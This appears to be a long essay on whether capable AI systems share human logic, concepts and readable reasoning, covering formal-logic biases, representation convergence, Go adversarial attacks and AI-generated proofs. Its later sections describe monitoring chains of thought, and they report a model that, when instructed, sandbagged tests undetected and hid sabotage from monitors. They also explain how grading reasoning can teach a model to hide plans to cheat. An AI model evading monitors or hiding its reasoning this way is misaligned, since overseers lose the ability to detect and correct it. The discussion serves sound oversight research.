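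Some human patterns also persist in capable models. Abe and colleagues gave nine models 160 versions of Wason's problem, and every model did better on rules about duties than on abstract rules. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved all of the problems about duties but only 70 per cent of the abstract ones, which is still far more than people solve. On the abstract rules, it mostly went wrong by choosing extra cards that couldn't break the rule, which would make sense if it sometimes read "if" as "if and only if".

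Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, found something like confirmation bias in nearly all of the nine models they tested. They told each model what is normally true of imaginary things with made-up names, then revealed further facts one at a time. The models handled facts that supported their current conclusion better than facts that defeated it. Several recognised that a new fact weakened the conclusion but kept it anyway. Belief bias can't explain this, since nobody has prior beliefs about the made-up things. However, a supporting fact requires no change of answer, so a model that just repeated its last answer would show the same pattern.

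Other models follow formal logic where ordinary people have good reason not to. Suppose Mary says that Paul will get 50 euros if he mows the lawn, and he doesn't mow it. Asked whether he got the money, most people would say no. Strict logic leaves the question open, because Mary didn't rule out paying him for something else. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, put questions like this to 313 people and 25 models in four languages. People gave the everyday answer more than 88 per cent of the time. Twelve of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, kept closely to the strict logical reading.

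Eight other models treated every "if" as "if and only if". This works for the sentence about the lawn but not for "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", since the pizza is there whether or not he is hungry. People were less consistent about such sentences, and took the second part to be true in any case only 57 per cent of the time. Models built for reasoning did no better or worse overall than the rest.

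Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, found a clearer effect of training for reasoning. They wrote 200 short arguments, and textbook logic and everyday judgement disagree about many of them. For example, in classical logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So from "2 + 2 does not equal 5" it follows that if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside. Almost nobody would accept this in conversation, but the reasoning models nearly always did. Models without the extra training often came closer to everyday judgement than the reasoning models when they worked step by step, even when both were built from the same base model. Comparing models with the same base gives better evidence that the training itself pushes models towards formal logic than comparing unrelated models does.

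The researchers used work in logic and linguistics to decide which inferences count as acceptable in everyday life, and did not survey the public. Asking whether a conclusion "follows" may also encourage a formal answer. But even when the researchers told the models to use common sense, the two gpt-oss models' answers matched formal logic about as often as everyday judgement in the disputed cases.

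None of these models uses a logic unknown to humans. The inference about the blue car is in logic textbooks, and a logician could have predicted that a model trained on formal problems would accept it, though someone relying on ordinary conversation would have predicted the opposite. A superintelligence could presumably work out which meaning of "if" a speaker intended, but getting better at formal problems doesn't guarantee that skill, which depends on understanding people.

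## Whether capable machines use human concepts and methods

Two reasoners can accept the same logic but sort the world into different categories. A gardener sorts plants into flowers and weeds, while a botanist sorts them by ancestry. Neither is wrong, but someone who knew only the gardener's categories would struggle to follow the botanist. A superintelligence might use categories no person has thought of, or use familiar ones in new ways.

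### Minsky's case for similar minds

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky argues that we should expect intelligent aliens to think like us because every problem-solver faces limits on space, time and materials. A mind that has to manage materials in space needs the concept of a thing, and one that has to manage its time needs the concept of a goal. He also argues that aliens couldn't learn from experience if they perceived whole scenes at once, without dividing them into objects. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion possible subsets of features, so a mind that didn't group some of them together would never see the same thing twice.

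His other reason is that simple ideas have few alternatives. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow went through the first few thousand Turing machines, which are very simple computer programs, in order of size. Most of these stopped, erased their data or repeated the same steps for ever. The few that did anything interesting all performed a form of counting, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. Minsky concluded that any mind that searches through simple procedures will find counting long before it finds anything similar but not identical.

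Arithmetic is also hard to change one fact at a time. If someone decides that 2 + 2 is 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Making everything consistent again only gives the old numbers new names.

Minsky calls his arguments "very weak" and allows that they may cover only the early stages of a mind's development. Beings far more advanced than us, perhaps including a superintelligence, might have concerns that we could not understand. Arithmetic is also his best case, since many other concepts are easy to alter slightly. Gardeners, for example, disagree about what counts as a weed. Work on bounded rationality suggests that if minds resemble each other because they face the same limits, machines with far more memory and speed should resemble us less.

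### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth makes a more general argument, which he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* divides it into two claims. First, only a small part of the information in most systems matters to anything far from them, and human concepts summarise that part. Second, many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same summaries.

The forum post *Natural Latents* gives the example of a gas. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but their collisions quickly wipe out almost all the information about where each one was. If the container is sealed and insulated, the average energy of the molecules stays the same. Anyone predicting the gas an hour from now needs that average and little else about the molecules, so an alien physicist would probably also have a concept of temperature.

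Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in a paper also called *Natural Latents*, ask when one mind's concepts must be translatable into another's. They imagine two Bayesian agents that make the same predictions about what they will observe, but explain the observations with different hidden variables. Suppose both agents watch 2,000 tosses of a bent coin, and the first explains them by the coin's bias. The bias has two useful properties:

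- Anyone who knows the bias learns nothing more about the second thousand tosses from seeing the first thousand.
- Anyone who sees either thousand can estimate the bias accurately.

The second agent may use a different hidden variable. But if that variable also accounts for everything the two batches of tosses have in common, it must contain the bias, because both batches share the bias. Someone who knew the second agent's variable could therefore work out the first agent's.

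The result is clear, but it doesn't identify which human concepts have the two properties. Temperature probably has them, but "weed" probably doesn't. Jenner, Lang and Chan, in *Natural Abstractions*, formalised several of Wentworth's earlier proofs but criticised the programme's progress and methods. The theorem also assumes that the two agents make the same predictions, so it doesn't guarantee a translation in the many areas where a superintelligence would predict better than people do.

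### Whether neural networks converge

Researchers can look for shared concepts by comparing neural networks. A network represents each picture or sentence as a list of numbers, or a point in space, and usually places similar items close together. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared networks by their nearest neighbours. They took pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and checked whether the two models placed the same items close together:

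$$\text{alignment} = \text{average over items of } \frac{\text{number of shared neighbours}}{k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of neighbours on each list. Suppose $k = 10$, and four of the vision model's nearest neighbours for a picture of a lighthouse have captions that are also among the language model's nearest neighbours for the lighthouse's caption. The score for that item is 4/10, or 0.4.

Better language models had representations more similar to those of vision models, although many of the vision models had learned from pictures alone. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had representations more like one another's. Huh and colleagues suggest this happens because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to favour simple solutions. They propose that networks are converging on a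 shared statistical model of reality. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's theory that an ideal reality lies behind what we see.

Even so, the highest score between language and vision models was about 0.16, meaning the two models shared, on average, fewer than two of the ten neighbours on each list. With about a thousand items, two unrelated models would score about 0.01, so the agreement is well above chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

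Later work narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of similarity rise with the size of a network even when there is no real similarity. Larger networks represent each input with a longer list of numbers, which produces more accidental agreement. Networks with more layers also give researchers more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report only the best match. To correct for both problems, they shuffled the pictures so that the captions no longer matched, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data usually produced.

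After this correction, measures that compare the whole arrangement of points lost most of their trend. On one common measure of this kind, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while on the nearest-neighbour measure it stayed near 0.85. More capable models are therefore more alike in which things they place close together, but not in the distances between them.

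Two models can also group the same pictures for different reasons. If nearly every cow in a collection stands on grass, one model may respond to cows and the other to cows or green fields, but their lists of neighbours will still match. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises this kind of problem and warns that measures of correlation can't resolve it.

Some of the similarity comes from the design of the networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models with random settings scored 0.864 on a measure of similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612. The exact figures may mean little, because Gröger and colleagues found that this measure can be inflated. The paper concludes that language models represent their inputs in similar ways but reason about them differently. It compares them to mammals, whose early visual processing is much the same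 across species but whose planning differs.

All these models also learned from photographs people chose to take and text they chose to write. Huh and colleagues accept that models trained on different information may never converge, and that some of the convergence may occur because researchers set out to imitate human abilities. The results are therefore weak evidence about a system that learned mostly from other sources, such as its own experiments.

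### A theorem about world models

A machine that designs sound bridges must know something about beams. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a precise result of this kind in *General agents contain world models*. "World model" has several meanings (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). In their paper, it means a set of approximately correct probabilities for what each action will lead to in each state of the world.

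Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent sees the whole state of the world and has at least two actions. It always acts the same way given the same history and goal.
- The agent can pursue any goal made of up to $n$ steps in sequence, or a choice between several such sequences. Its chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

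The theorem doesn't assume that the agent has consistent preferences or satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. It says that anyone who can see how the agent would act for each goal can work out the probability $P$ that an action has a given result, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The error is at most about 0.11 for an agent that can handle goals of 51 steps, and at most about 0.03 for one that can handle 501. These figures assume an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent that always achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible success rate.

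The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose pulling a lever sometimes opens a hatch. We tell the agent to pull the lever 100 times and give it two ways to succeed: the hatch opens at most 30 times, or it opens more than 30 times. The agent has to commit to one of these with its first move. If it commits to more than 30, the hatch probably opens more than 30 per cent of the time. We then raise the number until the agent switches, and the number at which it switches gives us an estimate of the probability that the hatch opens.

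Richens and colleagues tried a version of this on an agent in a small artificial world with 20 states and five actions. The model they recovered became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals, even though the agent violated the theorem's third assumption by failing completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their situation and agents that act partly at random.

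An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action is an exception. It can know which of two levers is more likely to open the hatch without knowing how likely either is, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover the probabilities from its choices.

The theorem is good evidence that a superintelligence able to carry out long plans would know much of what we know about how the world behaves. It is much weaker evidence that the superintelligence would share our concepts, because the researchers choose the list of states in advance. We can describe the agent's knowledge in terms of open and closed hatches, but the agent may divide the situation up differently. Richens and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't show whether the agent uses the model to plan.

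The theorem also allows a very capable agent to know almost nothing about rare events. If the hatch opens only once in a thousand pulls, the same formula allows an error of about 0.007 for the agent that can handle 51 steps, more than six times the true probability.

### The space of possible minds

Other writers expect minds to vary enormously. In 1984 the philosopher Aaron Sloman wrote about a space of possible minds, which contains people, animals and machines and has no single line between things that have minds and things that don't. Yudkowsky later argued that all human minds occupy a tiny region of this space. People inherit a mixture of genes from two parents, and the mixture would not work if the parents' brains had very different designs. Evolution has therefore kept human brains much alike, but nothing similar limits the design of machines.

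Yudkowsky also argues that if it takes a trillion bits to specify a mind, there are 2 to the power of a trillion possible minds, so the claim that they all share a certain feature has that many chances to be false.

This is a good reason to distrust claims about all possible minds, but only capable minds matter here, and they might have a lot in common. Huh and colleagues' point about tasks applies to them too, since fewer designs can do many things well than can do one thing well.

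The disagreement also depends on what counts as a mind. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, Wolfram argues that the weather performs computations as sophisticated as those in our brains, so if we call it intelligent, we have to call it an alien intelligence. Minsky would call something intelligent only if it could solve new and difficult problems quickly. The weather doesn't outperform people at intellectual tasks, so we can learn little about superintelligence from its computations. Trained neural networks are more useful examples because they perform such tasks, and researchers can look inside them to see how.

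### Two ways for a network to add

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, examined a small network that had learned to add numbers on a circle. On a clock, 9 + 7 is 4, because the count starts again after 12. This network's circle had 113 positions, so 100 + 50 was 37.

At first the network memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on new ones. With more training it found a general method, and it gradually lost the memorised answers. The researchers worked out the method in full:

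1. The network turns each number into an angle. One step round the circle is 360/113 degrees, so 100 becomes about 318.6 degrees and 50 becomes about 159.3 degrees.
2. It combines the two angles with formulas from trigonometry, such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$. The total is 477.9 degrees, which is the same direction as 117.9 degrees.
3. For each possible answer, it turns back by that answer's angle and takes the cosine of what remains. The angle for 37 is 117.9 degrees, so nothing remains and the cosine is 1, the highest possible value.

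The answer 38 also scores high, with a cosine of about 0.998, so the network uses several circles with steps of different sizes. Only the right answer, 37, scores high on all of them. On a circle where each number is 40 positions on from the previous one, for example, 37 still scores 1 but 38 scores about −0.61.

*Clustering and Alignment* (2024) compares this method to how people read a clock, although nobody taught the network trigonometry and schools don't teach addition this way. For the same task, some networks learn a different method, which researchers call "pizza". It uses the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle, because all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. *Clustering and Alignment* describes this method as "unfamiliar, but interpretable". A single network can also use several methods in parallel, according to *Mechanistic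 Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024).

Minsky may therefore be right that every mind will discover the same arithmetic, but minds need not use the same method to calculate. All these networks give 37 as the answer to 100 + 50 on this circle, and someone who knew the rules of the task could predict their answers without knowing which method each network used.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimates that the sum is about 92. Another works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer.

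When asked how it did this, Claude described the method taught in schools, in which you add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain addition from human-written text, but had to develop its own way of doing the sum internally. Someone who relied on the explanation would be wrong about the method. This problem also affects the longer reasoning that models write before they answer.

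People also estimate sums and check last digits, but they don't usually do both at once and combine the results, as Claude does. The same model also shares concepts between languages. When Anthropic asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness were active each time. It shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did. These features may come from human writing, though, and Anthropic warns that its tools capture only a fraction of what the model computes, even for short prompts.

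### What AlphaZero taught grandmasters

DeepMind's AlphaZero is more independent of human thought than a language model. It learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became better than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that people did not already have.

Researchers searched AlphaZero's internal states for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from worse ones it had considered. They kept only the concepts that helped to teach another program and seemed to be missing from human games, then chose chess positions that illustrated each concept well.

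Four top grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in some of these positions. They then studied AlphaZero's moves. When they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts, all four improved. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that people lack, but that this knowledge is not beyond human understanding.

This is encouraging but limited evidence. Four players are a very small sample, and some of their improvement might have come from practice with unusual positions. The researchers also discarded concepts that they couldn't teach to another program, so the experiment can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Chess is also a narrow domain whose rules people invented. A grandmaster already has concepts for almost everything on the board, whereas a superintelligence that studied proteins or economies might use concepts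 that take far longer to teach.

### Blind spots in superhuman players

Game-playing programs can also fail in ways that baffle people. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo, another program that normally plays Go far better than any person. The attacker learned to lure KataGo into building a loop of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, and then to surround the loop from outside. KataGo treated the loop as safe until it was too late to save, even in positions where an amateur would have seen the danger.

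The attacker could still beat KataGo when the program searched up to 10 million positions before each move, so more calculation did not solve the problem. The weakness was not unique to KataGo either. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the results. A retrained attacker still won 65 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version. After the developers added more examples, another attacker won 56 per cent against the May 2024 version, which was searching more than 65,000 positions per move. Both attackers still relied on loops, though the second built larger ones of a different shape. These win rates were lower than the original attacker's,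 so the training had made attacks harder, but it had not taught KataGo to judge loops in general. New attackers also beat programs trained through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and programs using a different kind of network. Programs developed since 2024 may do better.

Chess programs have weaknesses too. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for mistakes that people could detect without being able to judge the positions themselves. For example, once neither side can castle, reflecting the board from left to right does not change who is winning. A person who noticed the reflection would give both boards the same value. They found that a strong chess program sometimes gave opposite verdicts on equivalent boards, so at least one verdict must have been wrong, even if no human player could tell which.

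These failures are a problem for the view that a sufficiently capable system will have no flaws that people can find. KataGo was superhuman by any ordinary test, yet a person could beat it repeatedly in the same way. One reply is that KataGo only plays Go and does not learn from its losses between games, whereas a system with wider abilities might notice that it kept losing to the same trick and work out why. That is plausible, but it would require an ability that KataGo did not gain by becoming good at Go.

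Training may explain the blind spots. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, and large loops are rare in such games, so misjudging them had little effect on its results. Similarly, the theorem by Richens and colleagues leaves room for a capable agent to be badly wrong about rare events. People may avoid the mistake because they learn a general rule about when a group is safe and can apply it to a loop they have never seen.

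A system can therefore share human concepts and still have blind spots that humans lack. To win as often as it does, KataGo must recognise which groups are safe in nearly every game, and every Go player has that concept. It judges safety better than any person in ordinary positions, but worse than an amateur when there is a loop. If a machine shares a human concept, observers can expect it to apply the concept well in situations like those in its training, but it may still fail in unusual ones, including some that people find easy.

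## Whether people can follow a machine's written reasoning

A Go program shows only its moves, but a language model can also write out an argument, so people can try to follow how it reaches an answer. A step in the argument may be valid even if nobody has checked it. Following the step could mean verifying it, which a program may be able to do, or understanding it, which means seeing why it works and where else the idea might apply. In 1976, for example, two mathematicians proved that four colours are enough for any flat map by having a computer check well over a thousand cases. A person who read through all those cases would still not learn why four colours are enough.

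### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. One of them, Lean, breaks every proof into very small steps, and its kernel checks each step against a short list of rules that people wrote.

For example, Lean can build numbers from 0 and an operation S that gives the next number, so 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(1). Two rules define addition: $a + 0$ is $a$, and $a + S(b)$ is $S(a + b)$. To confirm that 2 + 2 is 4, the kernel only has to apply them:

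$$2 + 2 = 2 + S(1) = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4$$

The proof assistant Lean also applies rules of logic mechanically. It treats a proof of "if A, then B" as a procedure that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Applying that procedure to a proof of A proves B, without the further premise that Lewis Carroll's Tortoise demands before accepting B.

None of this takes insight, so the kernel can check millions of steps the same way it checks four. Until recently, translating ordinary proofs into Lean was slow, expert work. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in September 2026, a group of AI agents at Anthropic translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into about 13 million lines of code in 11 days. By November, Anthropic's researchers said they could do it in 30 hours.

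The kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its readers think it means. If someone's definition of "prime number" accidentally included 1, Lean would still accept valid proofs that used that definition. People therefore have to read the definitions and the final statement, though these are usually far shorter than the proof.

### A verified proof that nobody yet understands

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that a function closely linked to the prime numbers is zero only at the negative even numbers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2.

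The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared it correct. Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

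Andrew Sutherland of MIT also found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Those axioms imply the law of excluded middle, so the proof follows the classical logic in textbooks, however unfamiliar it may be in other ways.

Alpöge did not release a paper explaining the proof. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he first said a written version would run to over 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking and said the real figure was about 60,000. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. That includes Alpöge, who said he had pointed Claude towards a promising approach and Claude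 then made advances beyond his grasp of some of the mathematics.

But a proof's length is a poor guide to how strange it is. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team cut the code to about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5 per cent of the original. Much of the difficulty may disappear once mathematicians find the parts that matter.

Human mathematics can also be too large for one person to understand. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, fills tens of thousands of pages, and Quanta Magazine notes that no human had fully understood it. The company Axiom Math translated the proof into Lean and reported 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. But people wrote every part of that proof, so each part had been understood by someone. Most of the Riemann proof was not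 written by hand, so mathematicians have to work out its ideas afterwards.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede say that an argument counts as a proof only if people can share it, follow it and learn from it. By that standard, nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis yet. Their definition is a reasonable account of what mathematicians want from proofs, but it doesn't make the result less certain. Mathematicians can now rely on the many theorems that assume the hypothesis, even without knowing why it is true.

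### The October manuscripts

Most machine-written mathematics has had much less checking. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 groups of related results, from about 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that 127 of the 372 solved problems, about a third, came with formal code. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) later put the share of main results with a formal proof at about 42 per cent. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one proof and revised 14 others. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores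 y cuestionamientos* (2026), Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the results without formal code, because only human readers can catch mistakes in those.

Readers have had trouble with the manuscripts. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters that he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. But Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, noticed that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University had said that an earlier OpenAI paper, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, "is not written for humans". NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) adds that he thought the paper could help the field after serious rewriting.

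A badly written argument can still use familiar ideas. OpenAI's October release included a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said its proof used many things people had toyed with but never combined. Alpöge and Claude's proof looked completely different to him at first glance, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026). Yet Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called that proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people created. They may both be right, since a new argument can use old concepts. So far, the machines seem to be extending human mathematics rather than replacing it with something people cannot follow.

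People can also use a result before they understand it. OpenAI's claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, helped the number theorist Dongryul Kim avoid several technical difficulties in his own work. But in late November, 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) reported that the proof had not yet passed checking, and Kim doubted that anyone understood it. Outsiders know even less about OpenAI's claim that its model proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a theory used throughout particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI has kept that 1,147-page proof private while five physicists review it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

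### When the text and the checked proof differ

Even if Lean accepts a proof, the written argument that comes with it may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a simple claim: if $x$ is at least −1, then $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative. They asked GPT-6 Astra to put a faulty proof of this claim into Lean. The proof used the factorisation $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is wrong because at $x = 0$ the original expression is 1 and the product is −1. The model instead proved the claim from the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Lean accepted the code, even though the argument the model had been given was wrong.

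The same thing happened on a larger scale with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. At one point, the paper claims to control a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function (a derivative measures how fast something changes). The Lean code needs five, so it proves a weaker claim, and it uses a different calculation. Bastounis and his colleagues say that the code provides no assurance about the paper's reasoning, but they don't say that the paper is wrong. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

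Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities in ordinary language can be harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result concerns the worst cases, so a person or a program could still translate a particular paper well. But someone has to compare the translation with the original, which Lean doesn't do.

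### Why chains of thought start out readable

A chain of thought raises a similar problem, because it may not match the computation that produced the answer. In a small example, Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 did not match how it computed the sum. OpenAI published summaries of its model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 groups of results, so outsiders can't check how well the papers on the other groups reflect the way the model found the results.

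Chains of thought begin in readable language because the model learned to write from people. The model also relies on this text to solve long problems, because one pass through its layers allows only a limited number of steps in a row. If a model has 100 layers and a problem takes 1,000 steps, each of which depends on the one before, the model can't finish in one pass. It has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

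Nothing requires a model to write its reasoning in a form that people can read. A model multiplying 17 by 24 might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, so the answer is 408. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the answer would give the same marks to "340, 68, 408", or to any private code that ends in 408. If developers also penalise length, the shorthand scores higher. They could reward readable reasoning instead, but grading the reasoning is also risky, because a model that loses marks whenever it writes that it plans to cheat may learn to leave out the sentence and cheat anyway.

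Readable reasoning can also leave out a factor that influenced the answer. To test for this, a researcher can ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a note that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C and its chain of thought argues for C without mentioning the professor, the text has omitted the probable reason for the switch, even if every sentence in it is true.

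A model could work without text if it were designed to pass its internal state straight into the next round of computation, instead of choosing a word and reading it back. A "looped" model does something similar by running the same layers several times before it writes anything. With ten loops, the model with 100 layers could take all 1,000 steps without writing a word.

Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety researchers' alarm at reports that GPT-6 Astra uses loops. Several worried less about Astra than about later models, because other companies might take the method further until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard on keeping models' reasoning readable.

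### What OpenAI reported about Astra

According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, several OpenAI researchers put their names to a 2025 paper that called reading chains of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee AI. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage.

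These tests show what the model can do on request, not what it does unprompted. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That fits the argument about layers, because a model that can solve a problem in one pass can do so without writing anything revealing.

OpenAI considers Astra better behaved overall than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. This is encouraging, but if the system that raised the flags relied partly on the chain of thought, the number could have fallen partly because Astra revealed less there.

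OpenAI concludes that auditors will need methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought. Bertolazzi and colleagues used one such method on a small scale in their work on syllogisms, tracing a model's confusion between "valid" and "plausible" in its internal states without relying on its explanations. They knew which two ideas to look for, however. It would be harder to find an idea in a superintelligence's internal states if people had no word for it.

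## Whether reason alone settles what to want and how to choose

People might be able to follow every step of a machine's reasoning and still be baffled by what it wants. If reason alone can show which goals are worth having, a superintelligence would probably find them, and people could start to predict its goals by asking what there is reason to want. But if reason can only help achieve goals that come from somewhere else, nobody can infer a machine's goals from its intelligence.

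### Reason in the service of any goal

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who believes there is water in the kitchen will go there only if she wants some. Reasoning can show her that the tap is broken or that the bathroom is nearer, but on Hume's view it can't make her want water.

Bostrom applies a similar idea to machines. He claims that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. One of his examples is counting the grains of sand on Boracay. He calls this claim the orthogonality thesis because he treats intelligence and final goals as independent, like the axes of a graph. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind couldn't hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent one that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for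 long.

Chess programs make the thesis easy to believe. If a programmer reverses the sign of every score that a strong program calculates, it will search for ways to lose as skilfully as it used to search for ways to win.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on Hume's theory of motivation. Even if anyone who fully understands why cruelty is wrong gains some motive to avoid it, a superintelligence might have stronger desires that override that motive. Or it might never gain the understanding, because a mind could be intelligent in Bostrom's sense, which covers prediction and planning, but lack whatever faculty grasps moral facts. Defining intelligence this way makes the thesis hard to refute, but it also leaves open a link between ethics and rationality in some fuller sense.

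The thesis also concerns which minds are possible, not which are likely. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises writers on AI risk for defending a modest claim of this kind and then treating it as a reason to think hostile AI is likely. The criticism is fair where this happens, because which goals developers' methods produce is a separate question.

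### Whether some goals are irrational

Immanuel Kant and his followers think that reason limits what we may aim at. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) names Christine Korsgaard as perhaps the best defender of this tradition. On this view, any agent that seeks a consistent policy for acting in the world is thereby ethical. If that were true, and a superintelligence had to be a coherent agent, it would have to be ethical.

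Allan Gibbard replied to Korsgaard that there could be a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. A Kantian might ask whether Caligula would accept his victims acting on the same policy. But if he values suffering wherever it occurs, including his own, he can say yes without contradicting himself.

Moral realists, who think that some things are good or bad whatever anyone wants, can say that Caligula has missed a fact. Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays is meant to show that an end can be irrational in this way. The philosopher Sharon Street worked out what such a life would be like through a character called Hortense, who books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. Hortense knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there, and plan around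 her Tuesday self knowing about them.

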